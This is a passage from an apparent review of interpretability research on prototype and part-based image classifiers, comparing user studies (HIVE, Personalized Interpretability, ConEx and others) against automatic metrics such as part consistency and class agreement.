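The metric could also miss similarities that people see. A prototype that always matched red feathers would fail the part consistency test if the feathers were on the head of one bird and the wing of another, although people would easily understand it. But this is unlikely to be the main reason for ProtoTree's low score, because people mostly did not find its matches similar.

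Across the five networks, the rank correlation with part consistency is 0 for the first experiment and 0.5 for the second. Five networks are too few to establish a relationship, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The second experiment has no control to show how often people would call two random bird patches similar, so it is unclear how far above chance even TesNet's 43% is. Elhadri and colleagues also note that some prototypes do not look similar to their matches to human viewers, and call for similarity measures closer to human judgement.

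In an extreme case, Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on the seven animal groups with only one prototype for each. It classified about 88% of images correctly, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. They explain that an image only has to be closer to the prototype of the right class than to the others, however little it resembles that prototype. Such a network could have good class agreement, with foxes mostly activating the fox prototype, even though people would see no likeness between the prototype and the regions it matched.

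### Splitting prototypes that mix two things

In the user study for *Personalized Interpretability*, 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets, judged whether PIP-Net prototypes mixed different things. When participants thought a prototype did, they sorted its example patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else". The method, YoursProtoP, then copied the prototype and trained each copy on the patches for either Concept A or Concept B. Participants then said whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

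| Dataset | Judged inconsistent | More consistent after the split | Agreement between participants | Agreement with automatic sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 92% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 78% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 54% |

These percentages cover only the ten prototypes per dataset that an automatic search had flagged as the most inconsistent, not typical PIP-Net prototypes. The search looks for groups of patches with similar features within a group and different features between groups. High percentages therefore suggest that the search works, at least for birds and cars. The study included no prototypes that the search had rated as consistent, so it can't show how often people would have called those inconsistent too. Participants also judged splits they had defined themselves, which may have made them more generous.

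For pet prototypes, people agreed with one another only half the time. *Personalized Interpretability* suggests that some of these prototypes contained more than two concepts. If so, a prototype's purity can depend on who judges it, since two people may have good reasons to divide the same patches differently.

Before the split, the bird prototypes had an average purity of 0.84, meaning that the most frequent annotated body part appeared in 84% of a prototype's patches. PIP-Net usually reaches 0.92 with the same underlying network. People called nearly all of these prototypes inconsistent, although their purity was only slightly below normal. A prototype's patches can all show the same body part and still mix, say, dark throats with pale ones. After an automatic split, purity rose to 0.90 and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

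This study also tests whether each concept represents only one thing. As in Nauta and colleagues' toy example with suns and dogs, splitting a mixed prototype can lower intra-class agreement, because two photographs of the same species may then activate different new prototypes.

*Personalized Interpretability* similarly attributes the mixed prototypes of earlier part-prototype networks to the assumption that images of the same class should have the same prototypes.

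### Using explanations to identify the class

People can find a prototype clear and still gain nothing from the explanation. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether explanations are useful, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used bird species that most people can't tell apart, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

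| Result on birds | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct class chosen from four (chance is 25%) | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoTree's explanations hardly helped them distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. Difficulty reading its decision tree was probably not the reason, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree. The four-way task used only photographs that these two networks had classified correctly, so it does not show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when a network is wrong.

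Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its match. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's own similarity scores was only 0.06. Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either, but the published correlations and p-values imply that they had only about ten data points, too few to rule out a relationship. Concept vectors consist of such similarity scores, so if the scores don't match human judgments, two photographs can have nearly the same vector without looking alike to a person in the relevant places.

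Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 when they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better. This is a reason for caution with studies that rely on ratings alone, such as FaCT's.

Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for using fine-grained similarity ratings, which they consider unreliable, for drawing rectangles around prototypes that can include areas the network did not use, and for hiding the activation values. In their own version of the task, participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with its relative strength and class number, and guessed which class the network had predicted. They were right for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's explanations, 92.9% of TesNet's and 48.8% of ProtoPool's.

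But participants could do this without looking at the pictures. If eight of the ten strongest prototypes belong to class 17, the answer is probably class 17. A network whose prototypes only copied the label would do extremely well. ProtoPool did badly largely because its prototypes belong to several classes, and participants saw three class numbers for each. (It also needs many prototypes per decision. With only the ten most active, its prediction matched the full network's for just 12% of images, and Davoodi and colleagues tested people only on those images.) Like inter-class agreement, the task is therefore biased towards class-specific concepts.

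*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a pilot study that allows human performance to be compared with part consistency. In it, 33 people chose the true bird species from four candidates and predicted the network's decision. The study compared the team's own network, IsoPartFormer, which processes each part of the bird separately, with two other part-based networks and Grad-CAM, a heat map method.

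| Method | Part consistency | True class chosen | Network's decision predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2 | 25.3% | 33.3% |
| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| Grad-CAM | – | 40.4% | 38.4% |

PDiscoFormer's parts are much more consistent than ProtoViT's, but people who saw PDiscoFormer's explanations chose the true class no more often than chance. One reason may be that a part can mark the head in every image without showing how one species' head differs from another's. The evidence is thin, however, because the percentages correspond to only 99 trials per method, or three per person. ProtoViT's lead over PDiscoFormer is 39 correct answers to 25, and IsoPartFormer's lead over Grad-CAM is only three answers.

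Human performance did not increase with faithfulness either. Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from images and checked whether the effect matched the contribution the explanation had assigned to each part. The rank correlation was 0.11 for ProtoViT and 0.34 for PDiscoFormer. People did better with ProtoViT, even though its explanations reflected the basis for its decisions less accurately.

### The closest tests of class agreement

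Automatic benchmarks often do not measure human understanding. Monke and colleagues, for example, excluded fit with prior knowledge and relevance to the user from ProtoScore because these properties require user studies. Researchers who have checked metrics against human judgments have mostly chosen metrics for individual concepts. The user studies in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* cover automatic measures of how similar two concepts are, how clear a concept's examples are and whether they have several meanings. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) also support their claim of consistent concepts with a user study, but their method learns the concepts without class labels, and the claim is about the same part recurring in different images.

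*ConEx* (2026) has the study design most similar to class agreement, because it compares people's descriptions of concepts. Participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching concept from five candidates, all from the same class. They also say which candidates they recognise and describe those in one or two words. One score, which should be high, is the average cosine similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept. Another, which should be low, is the average similarity between descriptions of different concepts in the class.

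These scores have the same structure as intra-class and inter-class agreement, but they group descriptions by concept rather than images by class. Label copying would not help, because all five candidates belong to the same class. The scores also do not require every image of a class to activate the same concepts, so a model with separate concepts for male and female red-winged blackbirds could do well on both despite its low intra-class agreement.
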